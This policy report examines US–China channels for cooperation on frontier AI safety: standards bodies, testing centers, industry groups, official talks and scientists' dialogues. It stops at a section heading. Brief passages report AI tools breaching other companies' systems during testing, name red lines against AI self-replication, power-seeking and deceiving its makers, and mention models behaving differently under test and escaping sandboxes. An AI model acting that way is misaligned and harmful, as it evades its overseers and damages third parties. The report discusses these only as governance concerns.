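# US–China cooperation on frontier AI safety: channels, standards bodies and what they could share

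## The risks, the standards bodies and the industry bodies

US–China cooperation on frontier AI safety is the effort by officials, standards writers, companies and researchers in the two countries to work together to reduce the severe dangers of advanced AI, while their governments compete over the same technology. Developers in the United States and China build most frontier AI models, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The two governments held a first round of AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, but no second round followed. In 2026 they set up a new dialogue and agreed to create a channel for notifying each other of serious AI incidents.

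Diplomats rarely know how to test a model, and most of that knowledge is in technical bodies. The main American one is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Department of Commerce agency that houses a small testing center, CAISI. The main Chinese one is TC260, the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards, which also writes AI safety standards. Companies have the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) in the United States and the AI Industry Alliance of China (AIIA). A network of Chinese research institutes, known as CnAISDA, deals with foreign AI safety institutes. The American and Chinese bodies correspond less closely than their names suggest.

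### Severe risks that cross borders

Three dangers dominate the discussion. A model could find and exploit software flaws well enough to help someone attack a power grid or a bank, or could carry out the attack itself. It could give a terrorist the expert help needed to make a biological or chemical weapon. People could also lose control of an AI system, meaning they could no longer direct, correct or stop it.

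Loss of control in its full form is still the most speculative item on this list, but recent incidents have made lesser forms of it less speculative. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its systems had gone rogue during testing, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). Less than two weeks later, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reported that tools from OpenAI and Anthropic had breached other companies' systems. Those episodes involved AI tools acting against real targets that belonged to somebody else, though they are a long way from a system that nobody can stop.

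The two countries largely agree on the list of risks, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece on the website of a Geneva security policy center. It names cyberattack, biological and chemical weapons, mass persuasion, and autonomous systems that operators cannot reliably control, and acknowledges that the last is the most debated. The official documents only partly support this. TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework covers cyber and weapons misuse as well as loss of control. CAISI's mandate, as set out on NIST's page for the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center's newest name, is to focus on "demonstrable risks". The examples given are cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, but not loss of control. An organizer who puts loss of control on the agenda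 can expect the Chinese side to have an official text to cite and the American side to need a reason to discuss it.

AI failures in one country can reach the other by several routes. An attack launched by or with a model in one country can reach servers in the other over computer networks. A pathogen could also spread between them. The third route is the open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on their own hardware. The Chinese company Z.ai released one such model, GLM-5.2, on June 16, 2026, and CAISI later assessed it. If an open-weight model has weak protections, criminals in either country can use it equally easily, and the developer cannot recall it.

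In the prize essay *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (China Focus, 2026), Yaqi Li argues that as the two countries' models become more alike, both face the same kinds of technical failure, so a shared understanding of those failures becomes more valuable to each. Li seems right that the two countries are exposed to the same failures, but some shared dangers are harder to discuss than others. Cyberattacks are the clearest example, because both countries fear them from criminals and each also suspects the other of carrying them out.

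### The working vocabulary

Frontier AI risk management means identifying, measuring and reducing the severe risks of frontier AI, and deciding which remaining risk is acceptable. Suppose a company wants to know whether a new model is safe to release. It runs an evaluation, a structured test of what the model can do or how it behaves. For cyber risk, testers might give the model a copy of a corporate network and see how far it can break in. They compare the result with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the developer or a standard requires stronger protection. If the model crosses the threshold, the developer adds safeguards, which are measures that make the model harder to misuse or steal, or that limit the harm it can do. Examples include a filter that blocks requests for exploit code and tighter security around the model's parameters. Someone must then decide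 whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

The safeguard stage of this procedure works poorly for open-weight models. A filter on the company's servers has no effect once a user runs the model elsewhere, and a user with modest skill can train the model to stop refusing requests. The safety of these models therefore depends almost entirely on the evaluation before release.

Capability thresholds are hard to measure, so some lawmakers use computing power as a stand-in. According to the GCSP piece, South Korea uses a reference point of roughly 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of training, and weighs it together with capability and social impact. A developer can count operations before testing a model, but the count is only a rough guide to danger and becomes less reliable as training methods improve.

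A standard is a published document that sets out an agreed way of doing something, such as running an evaluation or reporting its result. Most standards are voluntary, but a legislature, a regulator or a customer can require compliance. This happens quite differently in the United States and China.

### NIST and its testing center

The President appoints NIST's director with the Senate's consent, and the director answers to the Secretary of Commerce. NIST has no member organizations. Its staff write its guidance, and outsiders take part by commenting. The AI Risk Management Framework, which Congress called for in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, followed the usual steps. NIST asked the public for information in July 2021, published a concept paper that December, issued drafts in March and August 2022 with workshops along the way, and released the first version in January 2023. Anyone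 could comment, including foreign companies and researchers, so a NIST comment period is one of the few ways a Chinese expert can contribute without a diplomatic arrangement.

The finished framework is not binding by itself, because NIST is not a regulator. Federal agencies must follow a separate class of NIST documents, the Federal Information Processing Standards. NIST guidance affects private companies indirectly, when a contract or statute refers to it. Texas's 2025 AI law, for instance, offers a defense to a company that discovers its own violation and substantially complies with NIST's AI framework.

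CAISI does the testing, and few public bodies have as much experience of it. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick dropped the word "safety" from its name. Lutnick said the center would still attend to security, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*. Developers let CAISI examine their models under voluntary agreements. Those with Anthropic and OpenAI date from 2024, and CAISI has since renegotiated them, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026. By then CAISI had done more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to Carvao (2026) in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington*. Carvao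 adds that the center's earlier work with Anthropic and OpenAI uncovered vulnerabilities that the companies then patched.

Two parts of CAISI's mandate still make it an uneasy partner for a Chinese body such as TC260. It must evaluate "adversary" systems, including Chinese models, for the US government and search them for hidden backdoors and foreign influence. It must also represent US interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" and help secure American dominance of international standards.

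The center is also small and unsettled. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). In April 2026 the White House pushed out a new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and Mullick (2026), in *Indian American Arvind Raman named Trump's AI safety chief*, reported that Arvind Raman would take over. By November the center still had no permanent leader, and NIST's head was also acting director. Any understanding that relied on a personal relationship with CAISI's director would not have lasted long this year.

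ABC News reports that the center has stopped publishing its research, and members of Congress began asking why in August. But NIST's page for the center includes the assessment of GLM-5.2, a model released in mid-June. The center may have stopped publishing after that assessment, or it may still publish reports on Chinese models. If only those reports continue, Chinese readers now see CAISI's findings about their own companies' products and little about American ones. In July, NIST opened another testing program, the AI Technology Evaluation, which grades models in selected areas on data that developers have not seen (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

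### TC260 and the route from voluntary to binding

TC260 has closer ties to a regulator than NIST does. The Standardization Administration of China, which issues national standards, formally oversees it, and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, guides its work. An electronics standards institute under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) runs its secretariat. Its members come from ministries, state research institutes, universities and companies, and firms such as Alibaba and Huawei help draft standards in its working groups.

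A Chinese national standard starts as a project proposal, which the Standardization Administration has to approve. A working group then writes a draft, and the committee publishes it for comment, normally for at least 60 days. Experts review the revised text, and the Standardization Administration issues it. Mandatory standards carry the code "GB" and recommended ones carry "GB/T". TC260 can also publish technical documents and practice guides under its own name, which is quicker.

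Recommended standards are voluntary under China's Standardization Law, but a regulator can make them mandatory in practice. Generative AI is the best example. In 2023 the CAC and other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. As Carvao explains, these require providers whose public services could shape opinion or mobilize people to carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities. The measures don't specify how to do the assessment, so TC260 set out requirements in a technical document, TC260-003, in February 2024. Providers must assess themselves against these requirements and submit the report when they file. They need a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 percent of a sample of the model's answers must pass. In 2025 the text became a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which is still marked as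 recommended. A company may ignore it in theory, but would then have trouble completing the filing it needs to serve the Chinese public.

When a Chinese participant calls a TC260 text voluntary, it is worth asking whether the CAC uses it in filing. The answer is important for frontier risks because the filing rules mostly cover prohibited content. The AI Safety Governance Framework is the text that covers weapons, cyber misuse and loss of control. TC260 and CNCERT/CC, the national cyber emergency center, issued it under CAC guidance in September 2024 and upgraded it to version 2.0 a year later. It is guidance rather than a numbered standard, and the Interim Measures predate it by more than a year. China therefore has binding rules and an official account of severe risks, but the Interim Measures do not connect the two.

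### The industry bodies and CnAISDA

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. It is an industry-funded non-profit with a small staff under an executive director. Its stated mandates are to identify best practices and support standards, advance research, and help government, academia, civil society and industry share information. It has no power over its members beyond what they agree to among themselves. No government agency runs it, though it works with some. For instance, the US Department of Energy's nuclear security arm and Anthropic built a tool that detects dangerous nuclear questions, and the method is reaching other developers through the FMF.

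Four Chinese government bodies, including the CAC and MIIT, guided the founding of AIIA in October 2017. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research academy under MIIT, runs its secretariat. AIIA's members include hundreds of companies and institutes from across the AI industry, whereas the FMF has a handful of frontier developers. AIIA cannot fine anyone either, but its staff work for an academy that advises a ministry, so an American company should assume that Chinese officials may read any document it gives to AIIA.

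CnAISDA appeared around the time of the Paris AI summit in February 2025. English sources call it the China AI Safety and Development Association or the China AI Development and Safety Research Network. Its members include CAICT and CCID, a think tank also affiliated with the MIIT. Other members include the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Qi Zhi Institute, both in Shanghai, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Tsinghua University's institute for international AI governance, both in Beijing. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a briefing on the coming US–China dialogue, warns against mistaking CnAISDA for a Chinese equivalent of CAISI. The network does not test models itself, although several members do. An agreement with CnAISDA would leave unclear which institute had promised what. The Beijing Academy's membership would also create legal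 problems, because the United States put the academy on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, in 2025.

CAICT is both AIIA's secretariat and a member of CnAISDA. That makes it an efficient place to start, but also makes it hard to tell industry, research and government apart there.

### The June 2026 executive order

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which created a voluntary procedure for giving the US government early access to powerful models.

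The procedure starts with security agencies developing a classified benchmark of what AI models can do in cyber operations and setting the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the signals intelligence agency, decides whether a model qualifies after consulting other officials. A developer may ask for this decision while a model is still under development. If the model qualifies, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. That release can come well before the public one, although summaries often describe the period simply as 30 days before release. By its own terms, the order cannot be read as creating a mandatory license.

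NIST has a minor role under the order. The Treasury, the NSA and the civilian cyber defense agency, CISA, are in charge and must consult NIST's director, among other officials. The order does not mention CAISI. Asia Society's briefing describes the benchmarking as coordinated with CAISI, which may be how it works in practice, but the order does not require it.

The administration finished the details of the cyber tests in early August. Rozen reported that an official would not immediately give the metrics or explain how the results would be reported. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on September 10. In October, Mingyan Liu objected in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet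 it, so no outside expert can catch an error. Liu proposes bringing in federally funded research centers as independent assessors and having NIST publish the criteria for trusted partners.

The US government now has an official threshold for dangerous cyber capability, but it is classified, so American officials cannot share it with China to compare thresholds. Comparison has to begin with unclassified material: CAISI's evaluations, NIST's guidance, or the thresholds that companies publish.

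### No single body in charge

Asia Society's main finding is that neither government has one institution that can evaluate models, weigh national security and industrial policy, conduct diplomacy and get a decision from top leaders. It calls this an "expertise-authority gap" because the people who can understand and evaluate the models are not the people with power.

Most of the expertise in Washington is at CAISI, with some at the Department of Energy, whose laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risk in a top-secret setting since April 2024. The authority to bind developers lies elsewhere. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export-control law against Anthropic. Asia Society describes an order that barred foreign nationals from using one model, Fable 5. *特朗普新任命的“AI沙皇”辞职，白宫AI战略再生变数*, an article by 张 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes a broader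 order that forced both Mythos and Fable off the market until Lutnick accepted the company's safety plan at the end of the month. On either account the US government can restrict a model when it wants to, and in the Chinese article's account CAISI played no central part. States can also bind developers, and the GCSP piece cites California's law on reporting critical safety incidents. Bills in Congress for independent audits and for a federal power to halt models were still proposals when Reuters reported on them in July.

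Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads the trade negotiations that the new AI dialogue grew out of. He does not directly oversee AI testing, but Amazon took its concerns about safety at Anthropic to him, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026).

Responsibility for AI is also split among agencies in Beijing. The CAC controls public AI services, MIIT oversees industry and technical standards, and the police and state security ministries handle cyber threats. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs represents China abroad but, in Asia Society's judgment, lacks the technical capacity and the rank to direct the others. The institutes that can test models have no authority to set national-security priorities, and they don't appear to have the working access to AI companies that CAISI has built.

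| Task | United States | China | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write guidance and standards | NIST | TC260 | TC260 works under a regulator's guidance; NIST does not |
| Test frontier models | CAISI (unclassified); NSA (classified, cyber); Energy Department laboratories (classified, nuclear) | Shanghai AI Laboratory and some other CnAISDA members | Government agencies face a loose network of institutes |
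| Bind companies | Commerce, through export controls; some states, by statute | CAC, through security assessment and filing | China's filing covers public services and is largely about content; US powers are scattered and no federal license exists |
| Speak for the government | White House, Treasury, State Department | Ministry of Foreign Affairs; Ministry of Commerce on trade | None of these can evaluate a frontier model itself |
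| Speak for developers | FMF | AIIA | A few private companies face a broad alliance with a state-run secretariat |

When the two bodies in a row meet, they can settle only the matters that row covers. Testers can compare methods, but they cannot promise that a company will adopt them.

Asia Society grants that distrust is fundamental but thinks weak institutions may be the more immediate obstacle, citing the 2024 Geneva talks. Generalist diplomats and White House staff ran those talks, and the channel did not survive the change of administration. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the incoming president also revoked the previous administration's main AI order within hours of taking office, and a better-staffed channel might have ended too. The case for involving technical bodies holds either way, since even two governments that trusted each other would need people who can interpret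 test results.

American policy has changed since the briefing appeared. On September 29 the White House announced a further executive order and an accord with AI companies. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) presents them as a choice to work with the industry instead of regulating it. ABC News notes that the administration has not explained how it will monitor the companies. Trump also ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy* (Open Magazine, 2026). This probably explains why CAISI is now officially CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Most documents that an exchange would use still have the older name.

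The Super Intelligence Force followed on October 4. It is headed by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). Vice President JD Vance and Bessent are also members (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). The Force is meant to coordinate federal AI policy, and Trump said it would also consult consumers, religious organizations and AI companies (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). It brings together more political authority than anything Asia Society surveyed. But it also puts an intelligence chief at the head of US AI policy, which will do little to ease Chinese suspicions that American AI companies are becoming part of the security state.

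CAISI has also moved closer to the White House. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's leaders to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that politics will now shape the center's findings, while others expect it to gain prominence and money. The closer relationship could help an exchange with China by making it easier for testers to get a decision on what they may share. It could also give their Chinese counterparts more reason to doubt the results.

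## Choosing a channel: official talks and unofficial dialogues

Someone who wants American and Chinese testers to meet has to decide who should invite them. The invitation could come from the two governments' new AI dialogue, an agency contacting its counterpart, an industry body, or the organizers of a Track II dialogue, in which experts meet without representing their governments. The official route has more political backing now than at any time since 2024, but officials have held few meetings on AI and published almost nothing about the technical content.

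### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to start AI talks when they met in California in November 2023, and their officials met in Geneva on May 14, 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation. Yang Tao, the Foreign Ministry's director-general for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation, which included officials from several other agencies.

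The two governments issued no joint text, and each published its own readout, a short official summary of the meeting. The Americans reported raising concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese reported objecting to American restrictions on China's AI sector and wrote that they wanted the United Nations to be the main forum for AI governance. Both called the talks constructive, but they never held a second round.

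Six months later, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Lima on November 16, 2024, Biden and Xi agreed on something more specific. They affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their readouts. They did not define human control or provide any way to check it, and Biden left office two months later. The commitment did not require either government to test a system or reveal how its nuclear command works, which may be why the leaders could agree on it while their AI talks had stalled.

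### Beijing and New York, May to September 2026

*Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi discussed an official AI dialogue at their Beijing summit in May 2026 but did not formalize it. The subject then moved into the trade negotiations. On September 20, Vice-Premier He Lifeng met Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer in New York. The Chinese readout, which China Daily reproduces in *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), is almost entirely about trade, but its last sentence says the teams "also held dialogues on AI-related issues".

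According to Lim and Kok, Bessent told reporters much more: the AI dialogue now existed, it might meet again in two months, and the United States had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. The meeting went ahead even though three US agencies had formally and publicly accused six Chinese firms of stealing the output of American models only twelve days earlier.

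Four days after the New York meeting, China's Ministry of Commerce called it the "first dialogue" on AI under the economic and trade consultation mechanism and promised to follow up through it, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). That description leaves out Geneva, where the Foreign Ministry had led. On September 28, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China was willing to keep talking through the "intergovernmental dialogue" on AI, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). The ministry had used the same name for the Geneva talks. Both ministries may therefore regard the dialogue as theirs, and anyone proposing an agenda item should find out which one will send the delegation.

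Including AI in the trade talks gives it the attention of a vice-premier, who far outranks the department head at the Geneva talks. But it also makes progress on AI depend on how the trade talks go, and the current trade truce expires in January 2027.

### The Washington summit and its two readouts

Xi paid a state visit to the United States from September 23 to 25. The White House then published its list of results as *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published its own as *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), on the news site ChinaTechNews, quotes the AI passages from both lists. The passages are similar enough to suggest that officials negotiated a common text, but they differ in a few places.

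| Point | US text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
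| Incident channel | Agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | Agreed to establish one for "AI incidents" |

The American and Chinese accounts differ most visibly in what they call the technology. The White House said the two sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) and CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. Either the Chinese negotiators agreed to "super intelligence" only for American documents, or the White House overstated what they had accepted.

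Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human, so a Chinese official who translated the American text literally might conclude that an "SI incident" could only involve such a system. A working paper for an exchange could give both official names once and then define the systems it covers, for instance as frontier AI models.

Both texts refer to the "next" exchange, so both governments were counting New York as the first. Neither passage names a delegation head, a technical agency or a test. The Chinese list also includes a planned memorandum on crisis communication between the two militaries, separate from the AI item. Foreign Minister Wang Yi added that the leaders had agreed to work together to prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026).

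ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes the summit as producing no major breakthroughs. It quotes Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who saw the emphasis on working-level contact as an attempt to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump expressed reluctance at the summit to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

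### Shenzhen and the missing November round

Expectations rose in the weeks before the leaders met again. In October the two sides were discussing whether AI cooperation could be one result of their next meeting, according to The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026). In an unusually specific speech on November 10, Bessent expected the dialogue to include an exchange of methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Agencies such as CAISI would do that work.

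Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, during the Asia-Pacific summit. Three days earlier, the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The meeting was friendly in tone, but disputes over chips and export controls remained open, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

The Chinese readout, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi called for more communication and coordination to guard against safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Xinhua presents this as Xi's own view, not as something Trump accepted. The readout does not mention guardrails, a session of the dialogue or the incident channel. The leaders did agree to draw up an action plan for the overall relationship,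 and officials could still include AI in it.

The phrase "minimum guardrails" comes from an NBC interview in which Trump said that both leaders thought it good to have guardrails, at least at a minimal level. Asked what "minimal" meant, he replied that they had not gone into definitions, according to B.T.'s *Trump* (2026), a Danish account based on Reuters. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) calls this an agreement in its headline, but the article reports that the term was undefined. The same day, Trump said he opposed strong regulation of AI, and Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) therefore contrasts the two leaders' approaches. Trump's remark favored guardrails but contained nothing that an agency could carry out.

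A second American claim followed on November 20, when Bessent said that the leaders had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). At one point in the interview, he said the agreement covered "any military decisions" that the technology makes, and at another, only the launch of a major operation. The first version could govern how an army chooses each target, while the second would not cover most battlefield uses. The Chinese readout does not mention military AI. The 2024 nuclear statement is firmer because both governments published it.

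The dialogue round due in November had not yet taken place when EconoTimes published *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) on November 17. Neither Xinhua's readout of the Shenzhen meeting nor AsiaOne's report of Bessent's remarks afterwards mentions a round, so it is not established that one took place. The governments could count the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen as the November exchange, since Bessent had said beforehand that the meeting would advance the dialogue. That would meet the deadline without any meeting between testers. Until one government publishes a readout with a date and the names of the delegations, an organizer should treat the November round as agreed but unconfirmed.

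Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### The scientists' statements

Scientists have produced more in writing than officials have. The best-known unofficial channel is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which brings senior Chinese and Western researchers together to agree on short public statements. The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit, organizes it with partners. Participants have included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell from the West and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang from China.

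At the first meeting, held at Ditchley Park in England in October 2023, participants called for coordinated global action and urged developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. At the second, in Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed five red lines. Under these, no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power improperly, help build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, or deceive its makers about its abilities or its likelihood of crossing the other lines.

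A list of red lines does not provide a way to detect violations, and the later statements dealt more with institutions. In Venice in September 2024, the scientists proposed that countries set up domestic safety authorities and agree on emergency preparations, including model registration and "tripwires" (warning signs that would trigger action). In Shanghai in July 2025, they called for developers to provide evidence of safety before deploying powerful models, and for red lines that outsiders could verify.

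It is hard to show that officials adopted any of this. TC260's framework, which discusses loss of control, appeared six months after the Beijing statement, and Xi's sentence at Shenzhen about human control sounds much like the Shanghai statement. But China's Global AI Governance Initiative, an official document, had already called for AI to remain under human control in October 2023. The first IDAIS meeting was held that same month, so the scientists can hardly have supplied the phrase.

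Unofficial dialogues are more likely to influence official talks through the people who take part. Yao heads the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, a CnAISDA member that helped to host the 2025 meeting. A Chinese scientist who has argued with American colleagues over the wording of a red line may later advise the officials who negotiate one. The American side has no equivalent link. The September text contains no red lines, and the administration is unlikely to want any because it has said it opposes strong regulation.

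The Safe AI Forum also meets Chinese scholars in other settings, such as a March 2026 meeting with scholars from Fudan University in Shanghai. Neither government credits that meeting in its account of its later agreements. The meeting matters to an organizer mostly for practical reasons, because it gave the Forum recent experience of arranging such an event and Chinese contacts outside the Beijing institutes.

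### The Brookings track

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, has run a dialogue with Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy since 2019. It has dealt mainly with military AI and has involved former officials and officers as well as researchers. Participants have worked on human control of AI-enabled weapons. They have also compiled a glossary of AI terms in English and Chinese, a modest but necessary product, as the two names for the official dialogue show.

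The 2024 nuclear statement is the official commitment closest to this track's subject. Participants had been discussing control over military AI for five years by then. But no public record shows that they supplied the wording, and officials had their own reasons to want such a statement.

China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) describes a public discussion that Brookings also held in October 2026 on what the new official dialogue should do first. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment argued for technical exchanges, which could improve safety practice without binding limits on either side. His examples were how to evaluate the risk of losing control, how to test a model that may behave differently once it recognizes a test, and how to build a sandbox, a sealed environment for running a model, that the model cannot escape. Sandboxing has become pressing for American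 companies because their systems broke into outside targets this summer.

Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested "selective sharing", beginning with limited information about incidents, some of it already public, instead of negotiating a full list of what each side must disclose. James Andrew Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, rejected arms control as a framework for now. He thinks the two sides see the risks differently and lack the data for such a negotiation, so standards and guidelines are a more realistic subject.

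Bessent's plan to exchange testing methods, announced five weeks later, is close to what Sheehan recommended. That may be a coincidence, since the idea was already circulating widely. Either way, an organizer can now present such an exchange as a way of carrying out stated American policy.

### What each channel can do

The channels differ most in what their participants can promise and what they can discuss. The assessments below are as of December 2026.

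| Channel | Current state | Authority | Technical depth | Secrecy | Survival when relations sour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official talks between leaders and ministers | Held in September; dialogue agreed, November round unconfirmed | High: can commit governments | Low so far | Good in the room, though each side publishes its own version | Poor to fair: can stop for years, but leaders can restart it quickly |
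| Contact between agency experts | Proposed; neither September text names an agency | Limited: can compare and recommend methods | High on unclassified testing | Good, within what each agency may release | Poor without political cover |
| Contact between industry bodies | No standing US–China arrangement | Limited to members' own practice | High on models and safeguards | Uncertain: Chinese officials may read what AIIA receives | Untested |
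| Unofficial dialogues | Repeated meetings since 2019 | None | Good on research, weak on confidential practice | Low: each government may hear what was said | Best of the four |

Unofficial dialogues seem most likely to outlast political quarrels. IDAIS met before and after the change of US administration in January 2025, while the official Geneva channel ended. Official talks between specialists have often been among the first contacts that governments suspend, because a government can show displeasure by cancelling them and loses little by doing so. In July 2024, for example, China suspended talks on arms control and nonproliferation over American arms sales to Taiwan, while other official contacts continued.

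Direct lines between governments also have a mixed record, and a channel that formally exists may still fail when it is needed. Lim and Kok recall that in 1999 American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after US planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

Secrecy involves a similar trade-off. Officials can talk in confidence, but outside experts may learn little from the talks. China's New York readout, for example, contained only one sentence on AI. Participants in an unofficial dialogue can publish everything they agree on, which makes their work easy to use, but they should share only information they are willing to let both governments have.

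### Regular expert contact or a leader-level deal

Supporters of a leader-level deal can point out that agency experts have no power over the competition between the two countries. If the main danger is that each side skimps on safety for fear of losing, comparing tests will not remove it. Only leaders could agree to slow down together, and only they could make companies comply. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that stricter regulation of frontier AI would need cooperation between the United States and China. In Lim and Kok's article about the proposed alert system, Manoj Harjani of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore expects the system to do little to reduce competition. An exchange of testing methods would reduce it no more than the alert system would.

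Another reason to start with official talks is that Chinese participants need a "green light" from their leadership, as Chan told the Brookings audience. A researcher at a state institute may be unable to discuss a model's dangerous abilities with an American agency unless somebody senior has approved the subject.

However, leaders have now had three meetings in 2026 to make a deal. On AI, they have produced a dialogue with two names, a date for its next session, and an agreement to build an incident channel. The Shenzhen meeting added guardrails but did not define them. More time might help, but Lewis's objection about missing data suggests a more basic problem. For example, leaders cannot set a limit on dangerous cyber capability if their experts have no common way to measure it. The nuclear statement avoided this problem because it required no measurement, but few other risks of frontier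 AI can be addressed that way.

If testers from both countries met every few months, they could find out whether they mean the same thing by "a successful attack" and correct misunderstandings before a minister repeated them in public. Sun Chenghao, of the Tsinghua center that works with Brookings, says the alert system does not require strategic trust first, only an acknowledgment of shared vulnerabilities. That applies at least as well to comparing unclassified test methods, where a failed meeting would do little harm.

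The weakness in the case for experts is that they need political permission, as an earlier attempt in nuclear security shows. In the 1990s American weapons laboratories and Chinese nuclear institutes worked together on protecting nuclear material, and in 1998 they held a joint demonstration in Beijing. The program stopped after American allegations of Chinese nuclear espionage became a political scandal in 1999. The two countries resumed cooperation with an agreement signed during President Hu Jintao's visit to Washington in 2011, and they opened a nuclear security training center in Beijing in 2016. The experts did useful work in both periods, but they could not keep the program going through the scandal, and restarting cooperation took high-level backing.

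On this evidence, regular expert contact is the better option now, provided that leaders or ministers specifically authorize it. General approval for talks on AI already exists, but the two governments have not said which agencies should talk, how often, or about what. A sentence or two in the action plan agreed at Shenzhen, or in a readout from Miami, would be enough. The governments could name CAISI on the American side and a testing institute on the Chinese side, set two meetings a year, and limit them at first to unclassified evaluation methods.

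If no such sentence appears, an organizer can still hold an unofficial meeting on published documents and invite agency staff to attend in a personal capacity. The staff could not commit their agencies to anything, but they could draft the agenda for an official meeting and learn which questions the other side is willing to answer.

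## Deciding what is safe to share

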